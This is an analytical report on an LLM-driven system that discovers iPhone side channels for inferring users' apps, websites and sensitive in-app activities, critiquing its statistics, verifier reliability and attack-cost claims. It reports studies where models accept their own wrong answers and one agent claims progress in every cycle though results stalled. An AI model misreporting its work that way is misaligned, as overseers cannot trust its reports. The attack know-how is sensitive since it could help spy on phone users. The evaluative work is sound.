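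The rule takes no account of how many traces the test used, although luck has much more influence on a small test. Suppose a signal is useless and the classifier simply guesses among c equally likely answers on n traces. *From pronounced to imagined*, a study of decoding speech from brain recordings, uses a standard formula for the chance of getting at least z right:

P(at least z right) = Σ (n choose i) · (1/c)ⁱ · (1 − 1/c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = z to n

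With 100 traces and 100 possible answers, two correct guesses are enough to pass. It is easiest to work out the chance of getting none or one right and subtract it from 1:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.26

So a useless signal would pass about 26% of the time. The table below repeats the calculation for other sample sizes, all invented to show how the rule behaves.

| Possible answers | Test traces | Correct answers needed | Chance that a useless signal passes |
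|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2 | 26% |
| 100 | 500 | 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 12 | 4 | 13% |
| 6 | 60 | 20 | 0.1% |

The false-pass rate of SCAgent's real test depends on the size of its calibration set, the small collection of traces used for this check. Xu and colleagues don't give the size in their paper, so readers have to look for it in the team's other materials. It can be at most 40 traces per event, because the team set aside the rest for the final test.

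The reported running time suggests a much smaller set. Checking one candidate took about 35 seconds, including the accuracy test, but recording 100 websites once, for only a second each, would take 100 seconds. SCAgent may have recorded several candidates at once or used fewer websites, or the 35 seconds may not include the recording.

A small set of traces could let many useless channels pass the test. Suppose the test used 100 traces, every real channel passed, and all 30 of Gemini's low-information rejections came from this test. Since 74% of useless candidates would fail, 30 failures imply about 41 useless candidates, of which about 11 would have passed by chance. More than a quarter of the 39 accepted channels would then be useless. With 1,000 traces, the expected number of useless channels accepted would be close to zero.

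Luck can't explain the strongest channels. Xu and colleagues report individual accuracies for six of the 39, and even the least accurate of these identified the correct website out of 100 options 67% of the time. Any channels that passed by luck would be among the other 33.

### A better threshold

Researchers who decode brain signals often run into this problem because their data sets are small. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites a demonstration by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers reached 70% accuracy on a two-way choice even though the labels were meaningless.

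One remedy is to let the threshold depend on the sample size. *From pronounced to imagined* set its thresholds at a 5% significance level, so that guessing would rarely reach them. It required 58.75% accuracy with two possible answers and 80 recordings, and 24.5% with five answers and 200 recordings. SCAgent's rule of twice the chance level would have required 100% and 40%. On any yes-or-no question, that rule would reject a signal that was right 99 times in 100.

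With 100 websites and 100 traces, a 5% limit on false passes would require four correct answers, while SCAgent requires two. With 1,000 traces, the limit would require 16, while SCAgent requires 20. SCAgent's rule is therefore too lenient for small tests and slightly too strict for large ones.

Another remedy is to shuffle the labels. *Investigating singing imagery as an additional or alternative control task* did this for one of its brain-signal experiments. The researchers repeatedly assigned the labels at random and reran the whole classification to see what scores luck alone could produce. SCAgent could do the same with its existing traces. Shuffling wouldn't detect a signal that drifted during recording, because the drift would match the real labels but not the shuffled ones. To keep drift from matching the labels, the team would have to record the events in random order.

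A small test can also miss real channels. A signal whose true accuracy at identifying websites is 3% would be three times better than guessing, but it would fail the check on 100 traces about 19% of the time.

### The missing comparisons

The number of real channels the verifier rejected is unknown. The published procedure does not measure candidates that fail on feasibility, so Gemini's ten background and sandbox rejections are based only on the model's judgement. Trying those ten in an ordinary app on an unmodified phone would show how often that judgement was wrong. Xu and colleagues could also retest the 30 candidates rejected for carrying too little information, using more traces, and then add each signal to a group of accepted ones to see whether accuracy rises. They report none of these tests.

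They also conclude that their results show the verifier is needed. It rejected about half of Gemini's proposals, but to show that the loop needs it, they would have to run the loop without it or with one check removed at a time, and they don't report such a run.

Without verification of the proposals, the finished attacks might still be nearly as accurate, because SCAgent picks the channels for each attack partly by their measured accuracy and would probably pass over useless ones. The list of discovered channels would suffer more, because every proposal would enter the database, including impossible ones. With nothing rejected, the search would also end only when its budget ran out.

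## When the verifier's judgement can be trusted

In SCAgent's main run, Gemini 3 Pro judged its own proposals, partly by reasoning alone, and Xu and colleagues didn't measure how often that reasoning was wrong. Researchers have measured this for other tasks, and the error rate depends on whether a model judges its own work or somebody else's, and on whether it judges by reading and reasoning or by taking a measurement.

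uGen, which writes proofs of concept, and ProcReverser, which infers hidden properties of processors, are especially useful here, because their developers varied these conditions on tasks close to side-channel research.

### Judging one's own work

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions about medical images. They then asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its own answer was right. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

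The team also had every model judge the other models' mistakes, without saying which model had made them. Some models are more lenient than others, and some mistakes are more convincing, so the researchers adjusted for both. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a paper from January 2026, objects to earlier measurements of this kind on the grounds that a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may simply be right. The objection doesn't apply to the comparison by Jin and colleagues, which used only wrong answers. Their results also suggest that a fresh conversation doesn't help much because the model may still misread the image. When they hid the proposed answer and had the model solve the problem again, it made the same mistake, or a compatible one, 79%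 of the time.

Using a different model as the judge helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random picks would match 33% of the time. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, likewise describes a panel of different models as giving real but partial independence.

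### Reading about a result and measuring it

A stronger verifier can't make up for missing evidence. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reports a small preliminary experiment in which an agent repeatedly revised its work and judged whether each change was an improvement. The agent claimed improvement in all 54 cycles, but the measured result stayed level or got worse in 56% of them. A stronger judge then read the full text, every change and its own earlier verdicts. Of the cycles it accepted, 44% had made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where the text itself showed whether the work had succeeded, the same judge accepted no false progress.

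SCAgent's documentation check faces both situations, since manuals state what an app may do but seldom what a feature leaks.

Measurements don't guarantee a correct verdict either if a model can explain them away. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four models the tools to inspect another agent's finished work, then added one false sentence saying that an expert had reached the opposite verdict. This reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that a model had got right without the sentence. In one case, the model confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied but still judged the work a failure. In 67% and 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, the model likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert.

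A proposer's confident description of a leak might influence a verifier in a similar way. The effect would probably be weaker, since Brown and colleagues found that a claim was less persuasive when attributed to another language model than when attributed to an expert.

### What uGen's four set-ups separate

The full version of uGen pairs a writing agent with a checking agent. Its specialised tools report details of the processor and measure the attack program's effects on it. Its reference documents explain the parts that models tend to get wrong.

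Dipta and colleagues used the Qwen3-Coder model and an ARM processor for the four set-ups described earlier. They counted a run as successful if the program recovered at least half of a secret they had chosen.

| Agents | Specialised tools | Reference documents | Successes in ten runs | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | No | 0 | 0–28% |
| One | Yes | Yes | 5 | 24–76% |
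| Writer and checker | No | Yes | 1 | 2–40% |
| Writer and checker | Yes | Yes | 7 | 40–89% |

The intervals in the last column aren't from the uGen paper. They use the Wilson formula, one of the methods that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small samples.

The agent that worked alone without documents made coding mistakes and misjudged the results. When an attack program recovers nothing, the program may be faulty or the chip may be protected. The agent often blamed protections or background noise, wrongly judged its program to be sound, and stopped early. Dipta and colleagues call this self-evaluation bias, though they don't say how many of the ten failures involved it. This bias could mislead a defender into taking a broken test as evidence that a chip is safe.

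That agent had the measuring tools in every run, so access to measurements didn't prevent the bias. But a separate checker without the tools did badly too. One timing cutoff that worked on the Intel and AMD chips consistently failed on the ARM chip, and the checker could notice this only with the tools. Without them, it couldn't reliably tell a badly chosen setting from a mistake in the code.

Giving the writer and checker the tools raised their successes from one to seven. If the tools made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Splitting a single agent into a writer and a checker, with tools and documents in both cases, raised successes from five to seven. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 65% of the time. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a checker needs measurements, but very weak evidence that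 a separate checker does better than an agent checking itself.

Dipta and colleagues also take the fall from five successes to one as a sign that separate roles aren't enough. But the setup with a checker also lacked the tools, and a fall of this size would arise by chance about 14% of the time.

### Predictions before measurements

ProcReverser uses the same language model for five agents, each with its own role: designing an experiment, reviewing the plan, writing the test program, diagnosing failures or interpreting the results. During development, Lyu and colleagues noticed that the interpreting agent would settle on one reading of the data and overlook the comparisons needed to rule out others. They added an evidence check called Discriminative Revalidation to stop this.

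The check begins before the experiment, when the designing agent lists the possible explanations, what each one predicts, which comparisons would tell them apart, and the numerical criteria for deciding. The system records these as registered predictions. If two explanations imply different answers to the question but predict the same measurements, the plan goes back for revision, because the experiment couldn't decide between them.

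After the experiment, ordinary code calculates the registered comparisons from the raw data, separately for each batch of measurements. If a comparison is missing, the system requests a repair to the test program. If the data still fit more than one answer, or contradict every listed explanation, it requests more measurements or a new experiment. The interpreting agent receives the evidence only when all the remaining explanations lead to the same answer.

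*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues for a similar standard wherever agents analyse scientific data. Agents can quickly produce plausible analyses that support a claim, so Fa and Culjak want them to spend their effort looking for ways the claim could fail.

Registered predictions can fail because a language model writes the list of explanations and may leave out the true one. If a false explanation on the list predicts the same measurements as the true one, the data will match it and it will pass the check.

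### The prefetching case

Lyu and colleagues use a question about prefetching to show what the check does. A processor that prefetches guesses what data a program will need next and loads it into the cache early. The test ran on a simulated processor with prefetching switched off, but the agents didn't know that.

The designing agent planned to test whether reading memory in order was faster than reading it in shuffled order, and whether a block of memory was already in the cache when the program first asked for it. The test program ran only the first test. Reading in order took 6.91 processor cycles per block, and shuffled reading took 15.78.

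Prefetching would explain this gap, but reading in order can be faster for other reasons too. Without the evidence check, the system went through three rounds of diagnosis and repair, in which it increased the number of scans, changed the amount of memory and shuffled the order differently. The gap remained each time, and the interpreting agent took this as proof of prefetching. That inference was wrong, because repeating a measurement that fits both explanations doesn't show which is correct.

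With the check switched on, the code detected that the data for the untouched block were missing and sent the program back for repair. In 200 trials of each kind, the block was already in the cache three times after orderly reading and twice after shuffled reading. In a second batch, the counts were two and three. All four counts were within the registered limit for "no prefetching detected", which was 5%, or ten times in 200, so the system gave the correct answer.

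The same kind of test can also give a positive result. On the SiFive P550, a commercial chip, the untouched block was already in the cache about 77% of the time after orderly reads and 4.4% of the time after shuffled reads.

Jin and colleagues tried a similar remedy on medical images. They looked for a visible detail on which two rival answers differed and had a model describe it without seeing either answer. They then used the description to decide whether to keep the original answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones.

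### What the roles and the evidence check added

Lyu and colleagues ran ProcReverser with and without the five roles, and with and without the evidence check. They made five attempts at each of 16 questions about the XuanTie C910, a commercial processor, and 20 questions about simulated processors. The success rates below are averages over all attempts, so they estimate how often a first attempt would be right. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and they largely determine the cost.

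| Set-up | Success on C910 | Success in simulation | Program runs per attempt | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 17.5% | 18.0% | 75 | 3.3 million |
| One agent, evidence check | 22.5% | 25.0% | 48 | 2.9 million |
| Five roles | 68.8% | 72.0% | 40 | 13.1 million |
| Five roles, evidence check | 81.3% | 83.0% | 23 | 12.9 million |

Dividing the work among five roles made the biggest difference, but it roughly quadrupled token use. The extra tokens alone probably don't explain the improvement. Five attempts by a single agent with the evidence check use about 14 million tokens, slightly more than one attempt by the five roles. Those five attempts included at least one right answer for only half of the C910 questions, and someone would still have to work out which answer was right.

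It is less clear whether independent judgement explains the improvement. The reviewer was a separate agent, but so were the other four, and each had a narrower job than the single agent that did everything in one long conversation. Lyu and colleagues didn't remove the roles one at a time, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the reviewer.

The evidence check added 12.5 percentage points to the five-role system on the C910, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.25 to 21.25. It didn't increase token use, and it cut program runs by 44%, perhaps because the agents spent less time on repairs that couldn't settle the question.

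The interval is probably too narrow. Lyu and colleagues calculated it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the original results at random, and they had only 16 questions. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals from small samples missed the true value more often than they should have. But the check also added 11 points in simulation and improved the single agent's results on both platforms, so its benefit is unlikely to be due to chance.

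### What this means for SCAgent

SCAgent uses one model as both proposer and verifier, but it doesn't rely on that model's judgement alone, because a candidate must also pass the phone test. The test measures accuracy, so the model can't dismiss a failure as noise the way uGen's single agent did.

SCAgent doesn't measure candidates that the model has ruled out, so measurement can't correct a wrong rejection. A model that is lenient towards its own work would reject fewer candidates, but its rejections wouldn't be more accurate. Using a different model instead of Gemini as the verifier might catch some of these errors, but Kim and colleagues found that different models' errors overlap, which suggests that many would remain.

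SCAgent also has no equivalent of ProcReverser's rival explanations, so the reason why a signal passes remains the model's guess. For the motion sensor reading discussed earlier, the rival explanations are the website and drift. The team could tell them apart by visiting the websites in random order. Accuracy should hold up if the website is responsible and fall towards chance if drift is. Registering that prediction before the recording would make it harder to explain away an awkward result.

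### Tasks with known answers

We can't infer how often SCAgent's verifier is right from the success rates of uGen and ProcReverser, because those two systems were scored on tasks with known answers.

uGen had the most help. It was reproducing a published attack, and its developers knew the secret that the program was supposed to recover. Its reference documents came from comparing failed attempts with working code. An expert had to revise one of the six documents written for Qwen3-Coder on this attack, and five of the eight written for GPT-4o. When the team withheld the documents in another experiment, Qwen3-Coder failed in all ten runs, even with a separate checker. Nobody could write such documents for a side channel that hasn't been discovered yet.

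Lyu and colleagues didn't give ProcReverser the answers, but they scored it only on questions they could answer independently. These may be easier than average, since someone had already answered them. The model might also have seen public information about the C910 during training. The simulated processors partly address this concern, because the team could change their settings and hide the changes. When they changed the capacity of one internal store from 8 entries to 16, ProcReverser's estimate changed from 8 to 16.

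On the P550, ProcReverser reported conclusions for 23 of 26 properties and left three undetermined. Leaving some undetermined is a good sign in a system meant to avoid overclaiming, but there were no reference answers for this chip, so the 23 conclusions have no accuracy figure.

The full system failed in 15 of its 80 attempts on the C910, including all five attempts at one question about how long the processor keeps working on instructions that it will later discard. Lyu and colleagues don't say how many of these failures were wrong answers that passed the evidence check and how many were incomplete or undecided. Without that breakdown, users can't tell how often an approved answer is wrong. They need that rate to decide whether to trust an approved answer, and it can be very different from the overall failure rate.

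SCAgent's team can measure how accurately a signal identifies websites because it knows which website was open during each recording, but it has no ground truth for checking the verifier's verdicts.

Xu and colleagues could still test the verifier on known cases. The channels from the earlier iPhone studies should pass if Apple still allows the readings, and readings that Apple has since blocked should fail. Mixing these cases with new proposals, without telling the model which were which, would give error rates for acceptances and rejections. These might be lower than the true rates for unfamiliar channels, because the model could recognise the old ones from published papers.

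## What the iPhone study found, and what its numbers support

Unlike the verifier's verdicts, SCAgent's finished attacks have measured accuracies, which Xu and colleagues compare with those of the two earlier iPhone studies.

### The test set-up

The team took most of its measurements on an iPhone 14 with iOS 16.3 and the rest on an iPhone 13 with iOS 15.3. It chose these older versions because it had no stable jailbreak for iOS 17 or later. The targets were the 100 free apps with the most reviews in Apple's App Store and the 100 most popular websites in a public ranking, opened in the phone's default browser.

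Fifty recordings of each app and website gave 5,000 app traces and 5,000 website traces. In each set, 4,000 traces served as labelled examples and the other 1,000 as the test, so one test trace changes the result by 0.1 percentage points.

### What "new" means

Xu and colleagues report 39 new channels across 24 system interfaces. They count a channel as new if no earlier study of the iPhone's operating system had reported that specific measurement as exploitable by an unprivileged app. The underlying physical effect can be old. For example, the team acknowledges that researchers had known for years that programs slow each other down when they share a cache. The team also instructs the proposer to start from academic papers on known leaks and look for counterparts on the iPhone.

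Of the 39, eleven memory counters and three network counters are closer to earlier work than the rest, because they come from two interfaces that both earlier iPhone studies had used. The 2023 keyword search probably flagged many of these values among its 1,053 candidates without choosing them for an attack. One of the memory counters appears, from its label, to be the one Wang and colleagues used to recognise websites. If so, it isn't new even by the team's own definition.

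Most of the other 25 are delays, and these are better evidence of the language model's usefulness. A keyword search for documented numbers can't find a delay, because the number doesn't exist until an app times something. Xu and colleagues name six of the new channels as the most effective. One is a reading of free storage, and the other five are timing variations that arise when apps share the phone's hardware.

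Each of these six channels is strong on its own. The storage reading alone was enough to identify the right app 93.1% of the time and the right website 71.7% of the time. The timing channels scored between 81.7% and 84.1% on apps and between 67.0% and 81.6% on websites. In 2023, the best single channel reached 73.7% on apps.

### The headline results

| Attack | Apps | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 study | 89.2% | 68.5% |
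| 2023 study | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| SCAgent, all channels | 98.1% | 96.7% |
| SCAgent, new channels only | 95.0% | 90.1% |

The attack with all channels could use the 11 that the earlier studies had reported, but the model that picks channels chose only four of them. For the last row, the team removed all 11 before building the attack. For apps, the storage reading alone comes within two points of that row's result. Combining the new channels matters more for websites, where the best single one reached 81.6%.

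The first two rows are the earlier studies' published figures, measured on other phones. The 2018 team used an iPhone 7 with iOS 10 and ten recordings per app. The 2023 team used an iPhone XR and an iPhone 11, neither jailbroken, and read its channels five times as often as SCAgent does. Any of these differences could explain a gap of a point or two between rows. Xu and colleagues note that the new channels alone beat the 2023 attack on apps by 0.9 points, which is nine traces out of 1,000.

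### Better channels or a better classifier

SCAgent also uses a different classifier from the earlier attacks. It runs each trace through 10,000 random pattern detectors, a method called ROCKET, and condenses their responses into 250 numbers. TabPFN, the model pretrained on artificial tables, then compares those numbers with the labelled examples and gives a probability for each possible answer.

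Xu and colleagues ran two experiments that help separate the causes of the improvement. One kept SCAgent's channels but swapped in older classifiers, including InceptionTime, the deep neural network from the 2023 study. The other kept SCAgent's classifier but swapped in the channel sets from the two earlier studies. With those sets, the classifier scored 97.7% and 97.8% on apps, and 91.9% and 93.6% on websites. The table below uses the better result in each case.

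| Channels | Classifier | Apps | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 study | InceptionTime | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| SCAgent, all | InceptionTime | 94.9% | 96.2% |
| Best earlier set | SCAgent's | 97.8% | 93.6% |
| SCAgent, all | SCAgent's | 98.1% | 96.7% |

The first row again comes from the 2023 team's own phones, but the other three come from Xu and colleagues and are safer to compare with one another. On apps, the new classifier adds 3.2 points and the new channels add 0.3, or three traces. On websites, the channels add 3.1 points, which is too many to attribute to chance with 1,000 test traces, and the classifier adds half a point, which could be chance.

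The search for new channels improved website recognition but barely affected app recognition, where the older channels left little room for improvement. With the same classifier, the new channels alone did slightly worse than either earlier set on both tasks, scoring 95.0% against at least 97.7% on apps and 90.1% against at least 91.9% on websites. They were still very effective as a substitute for the known channels, which supports the team's more important claim that an attacker who lost every previously reported channel could still succeed.

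### A puzzle in the older channels

The SCAgent experiment's result for the six counters from 2018 is hard to reconcile with the 2023 study. Wang and colleagues tried those counters on their own phones and got 78.2% on apps, about 16 points below the set they had selected. In the SCAgent experiment, the 2018 counters scored at least 97.7%, and the two sets were only a tenth of a point apart.

The new classifier probably can't account for all of that. On SCAgent's channels it cut the error rate from 5.1% to 1.9%, removing about 63% of the mistakes. If it did the same for the 2018 counters, their accuracy would reach about 92%. Something else seems to have made the apps easier to tell apart in these recordings.

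The difference could come from the phones, the newer versions of the apps or the automated way of launching them. A more worrying possibility is drift, which also makes the motion sensor reading hard to interpret. A counter of bytes received rises as the phone is used, so if the team recorded all of one app's launches before moving to the next, the counter's level would reveal which app was launched. Both earlier iPhone studies used the change from one reading to the next, which removes the level. Xu and colleagues don't describe this step, although their software may perform it.

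The same doubt applies to free storage, the strongest single channel for apps. This explanation also fits the attack's accuracy on apps at low refresh rates, which stayed above 98% when the team cut the rate from 100 to 5. A similar cut had lowered the 2023 attack's accuracy from 89.2% to 78.0%. A slowly drifting level would still be detectable at the lower rate, but so would a real signal that is large and slow, such as an app writing many temporary files when it opens.

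None of this shows that the results are wrong. Besides recording in random order, the team could check for drift by training on one day's traces and testing on another's.

### Activities inside apps

The team also tested SCAgent on the 18 events inside apps. With six activities per app, guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

| App | All channels | New channels only |
|---|---|---|
| Trip (travel) | 98.57% | 92.86% |
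| Flo (reproductive health) | 97.14% | 94.29% |
| TikTok (templates and filters) | 98.33% | 98.33% |

The Flo activities are the most sensitive. Besides pregnancy tracking, they include logging a period and logging unprotected sex.

The two decimal places make these results look more precise than they are. Six activities with ten test recordings each should give 60 test traces per app. The TikTok figure fits one mistake in 60. The Trip and Flo figures don't match any whole number of correct answers out of 60, but they do match whole numbers out of 70, so the team may have included a seventh class or some extra recordings. If so, Flo's 97.14% is 68 correct out of 70, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 90% to 99%. With the earlier channels removed, there were two more mistakes, too few to tell whether removing them made a difference.

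Even the bottom of that interval is far above guessing, so the basic finding that these activities leave distinguishable traces holds despite the small samples. The design of the test is a bigger limitation. The test supplied the identity of the open app, and the classifier only had to choose among six activities. A real attacker would first have to recognise the app, and errors at that step would add to errors in identifying the activity. The user might also be doing something outside those six activities, such as reading an article or changing a password, and the published test doesn't show how the classifier would label that.

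### Other phones and a newer system

In the main tests, the labelled examples and the test traces came from the same iPhone 14, which researchers used with test accounts. A real attacker would train on one phone and spy on a stranger's, which would have different accounts, stored files and background apps.

Xu and colleagues took a step towards this by training one website classifier on traces from both their phones, as an attacker might if they didn't know which model the victim owned. With all channels, accuracy was 95.3% on the iPhone 14 and 95.0% on the iPhone 13. With only the new channels, it fell from 90.1% to 86.0% on the iPhone 14 and was 89.6% on the iPhone 13. The team calls this a black-box setting, but the classifier was trained on labelled examples from both phones it was tested on.

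Wang and colleagues ran a harder test in 2023. They trained on an iPhone XR with iOS 14.2 and tested on an iPhone 11 with iOS 16.2, after some of the apps had probably been updated. Accuracy was 88.0% on 250 launches of 50 apps, compared with 94.1% on the original phone. SCAgent's attack would still be effective after a drop of that size, but nobody has reported an equivalent test for the new channels. Delays on shared hardware could transfer less well than counters because the delays depend on chip speed.

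The tests on iOS 26.4.2 are better evidence that the leaks matter today. For websites, the team recorded 4,800 training traces and 1,200 test traces, and accuracy was 96.5%, almost the same as on the old system. The team could not automate app launches, so people launched each of 100 apps five times by hand, four for training and one for testing. Accuracy for apps was 82.0%, with a 95% interval from about 73% to 88%.

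The classifier had a tenth of the usual training examples, so the lower figure for apps doesn't show that Apple had improved its protection. It had four examples per target, whereas in the main tests 16 were enough to keep accuracy close to 90% or above. These launches also reduce the concern about jailbroken phones. A person was tapping the screen, and the phone was presumably unmodified because the team had no stable jailbreak for recent systems. The concern about recording order remains, since order could affect five launches in a row as easily as 50.

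No independent replication or detailed critique of the study seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Xu and colleagues withheld their raw traces for privacy reasons, so outsiders would have to make new recordings to check the results.

### A closed list of answers

Every test trace in the main experiments came from one of the 100 listed apps or websites, a setup known as a closed-world test. The attacker has the broader stated goal of finding out whether the user opened any of the targets during a certain period. To measure that, the team would need traces in which the user opened something else, and it reports no such test.

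Researchers who study attacks on Tor, a network that hides browsing by relaying encrypted traffic, have argued for years about how realistic their tests are. In these attacks, the attacker tries to recognise websites from traffic patterns. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) describes the closed-world test as a controlled way to compare attacks that doesn't fully reflect how people browse. In an open-world test, the attacker monitors a small set of sites, but users also visit a much larger set of others. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2025) cites work on real Tor traffic in which accuracy could exceed 95% when the attacker monitored five popular sites but fell below 80% with 25. These numbers don't carry over to the iPhone study because Tor attackers see network traffic instead of a phone's counters and delays, but they show how sharply a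 good laboratory result can weaken as the number of monitored sites grows.

Wang and colleagues' 2023 iPhone test with 500 unfamiliar apps provides closer evidence. The best system fell from 94.1% to 86.0%. A classifier built on ROCKET, the feature method SCAgent uses, fell from 86.1% to 51.0%, hardly better than answering "unknown" every time. SCAgent feeds its features to a different model, whose uncertainty estimates may be better. Until someone tests SCAgent on unfamiliar apps, the 98.1% describes only how well it sorts apps already on its list.

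### Rare events

Suppose an attacker wants to know when someone opens a particular health app. What matters to the attacker is how many of the alarms are real, a figure called precision. It depends on how rare the event is:

precision = TPR / (TPR + r × FPR)

Here TPR is the share of real openings the detector catches, FPR is the share of other launches it wrongly flags, and r is the number of other launches for each real opening. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) reports a version of this measure for several monitored sites at once, so readers can see which ratio a result is based on.

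A hypothetical detector catches 98% of the times a user opens the health app and wrongly flags 0.5% of other app launches. The 98% is invented, though close to SCAgent's accuracy, and the 0.5% is the false-alarm rate at which *Reality Check* compares attacks. If the user opens other apps ten times for each time they open the health app, 95% of the alarms are real. That share falls to 66% with 100 other launches and to 16% with 1,000.

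Ignoring this effect is called the base-rate fallacy, which *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists among the common pitfalls in security research. Closed-list accuracy is most misleading for rare events, and the events people most want to keep private are often rare.

At a ratio of 1,000 to one, nine in ten alarms would be real only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one launch in 9,000. A test with 1,000 traces is too small to establish that. Even if the detector raised no false alarms in 1,000 unfamiliar launches, its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, and at that rate three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

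An attacker who watches for weeks can be more accurate by waiting for several alarms before drawing a conclusion, as long as the false alarms are random. But if they come from one harmless app that resembles the target and that the user opens every morning, waiting will only make the attacker more confident in the wrong answer.

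## Whether automation makes privacy attacks cheaper

Xu and colleagues paid only a few dollars in language-model fees to search for leaks, and they conclude that cost is a low barrier to attacks like theirs. If they are right, more people could afford to spy on phone users. But a small bill for one part of an attack doesn't make the whole attack cheap. The worry rests on five premises:

1. Proposer and verifier loops find leaks that are missing from the lists defenders already have.
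2. Running such a loop costs little.
3. The loop replaces expertise that few attackers have.
4. The steps that remain don't stop an attacker.
5. Attackers would choose this route over the alternatives.

The published evidence is best for the premises at the top of this list and thinnest for those at the bottom.

### Leaks that aren't on a list

SCAgent's attacks still worked after the team removed every channel reported in earlier iPhone studies. The team meant this test to represent a stricter App Store, whose reviewers reject apps that query the known channels heavily. Reviewers working from a list of known leaks would miss a timing leak that nobody had reported.

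For recognising apps, an automated search for new channels saves an attacker money only once Apple has closed the known channels or started rejecting apps that use them. With SCAgent's classifier, the channels from the 2018 and 2023 studies recognised apps slightly better than the new ones did. An attacker who only wanted to recognise apps could have copied the channels from those two papers and spent nothing on discovery. Xu and colleagues don't report how well the older channels work by themselves on iOS 26.4.2, so it is unclear whether copying them would still work.

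SCAgent also lists private events worth inferring. The language model is more useful for going through many apps quickly, including those an attacker has never opened, than for guessing the obvious, such as that a period-tracking app holds sensitive information.

### What a search costs

Xu and colleagues give fees and running times for each step. The table shows totals calculated from these figures for one app and the 80 proposals of the main run.

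| Step | Model fees | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring one app for sensitive events | $1.98 | 57 minutes |
| Proposing eight batches of candidates | $1.44 | 16 minutes |
| Verifying 80 candidates | $0.32 | 47 minutes |
| Building the classifier | Not given | 2 minutes |
| Total | $3.74 | About 2 hours |

The search for channels accounts for $1.76 of this, or about 4.5 cents for each of the 39 accepted channels. An attacker who only wants to recognise whole apps or websites can skip the exploration. An attacker who wants to detect events inside a second app could reuse the channel database and pay only the $1.98.

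These figures cover only the fees for calling a language model, not phones, computers, test accounts or staff. They also leave out the work of building SCAgent, including any failed versions. The largest missing item is probably the recordings, since each of the two main benchmarks used 5,000 labelled runs. If each run took 30 seconds including the reset (an invented figure), one benchmark would occupy a phone for about 42 hours.

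An attacker could manage with fewer runs, since 16 training examples per target kept accuracy close to 90% or above. That comes to 1,600 runs, or about 13 hours at the same pace. The 400 training launches that people made by hand on iOS 26.4.2 would take a little over three hours. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, that labor would cost $100, which is more than 25 times the model fees but still very little for a criminal group or a company.

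It is harder to say how much SCAgent saves, because Xu and colleagues don't compare its costs with those of a manual search or a keyword search. They argue that its pretrained classifier reduces the work of recording, and contrast it with a hypothetical attacker who records 1,000 targets 1,000 times each, a million runs for a single channel. But the earlier iPhone studies needed no more recordings per app than SCAgent did. Compared with those studies, SCAgent mainly saves the time a specialist would have spent thinking of channels, and nobody has published an estimate of that time.

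### Whose expertise it replaces

uGen offers the most striking price. Dipta and colleagues report that it can write a working proof of concept for $1.25 in under four minutes, and they describe the finished system as one that a non-expert can use. Its best success rates were 100% on one known attack and 80% on another, with different language models. Failures raise the average price a little. At an 80% success rate, if failed runs cost as much as successful ones, each working program would cost about $1.56.

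But the $1.25 covers only the last stage, after experts have prepared the material. uGen reproduces published attacks. For each one, people wrote a description of the attack and its target program, then added comments to a working example explaining the purpose of each part. uGen drew its reference documents from these examples, with an expert's help where needed.

Some of that preparation may have to be repeated. Dipta and colleagues kept a separate set of documents for each family of models because they found that documents that helped one family often didn't help another. The user also has to describe the program under attack and supply questions about the parts the attack needs. A non-expert could copy these questions from someone who understands the attack, but probably couldn't write them.

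Even so, one expert can prepare material that any number of people can reuse, which makes expertise less scarce for known attacks. The three models in the study came out between May 2024 and July 2025, and a late-2026 model may need much less help. uGen's dependence on reference documents is therefore weak evidence that attackers will keep needing them.

An undiscovered leak has no working example to mark up. SCAgent does part of a specialist's job in finding such a leak, but specialists wrote its instructions, supplied the known channels it started from, and could recognise a broken measurement. Xu and colleagues ran no user study, so their work doesn't show whether a programmer without that background could get the same results.

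*LLM agents security duality*, a survey by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), includes fully automated attack chains among the offensive uses of language-model agents. An agent's ability to carry out a chain of steps is relevant, but it doesn't show how much less an attacker would need to know about side channels.

### The work that remains

According to Xu and colleagues, people were needed only to set up the experiments. They installed the apps, created accounts where required, and matched each event found on Android to the same steps on the iPhone. The team also chose the 18 events to test and launched apps by hand on the recent system. None of this takes rare skill, and an attacker could pay someone to do most of it.

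A real attack takes work that the experiments didn't need. The attacker has to build an app that people want, get it onto their phones and keep it there. The app also has to be running when the private event happens, so a spying app disguised as an audio player records nothing on days when the user doesn't open it.

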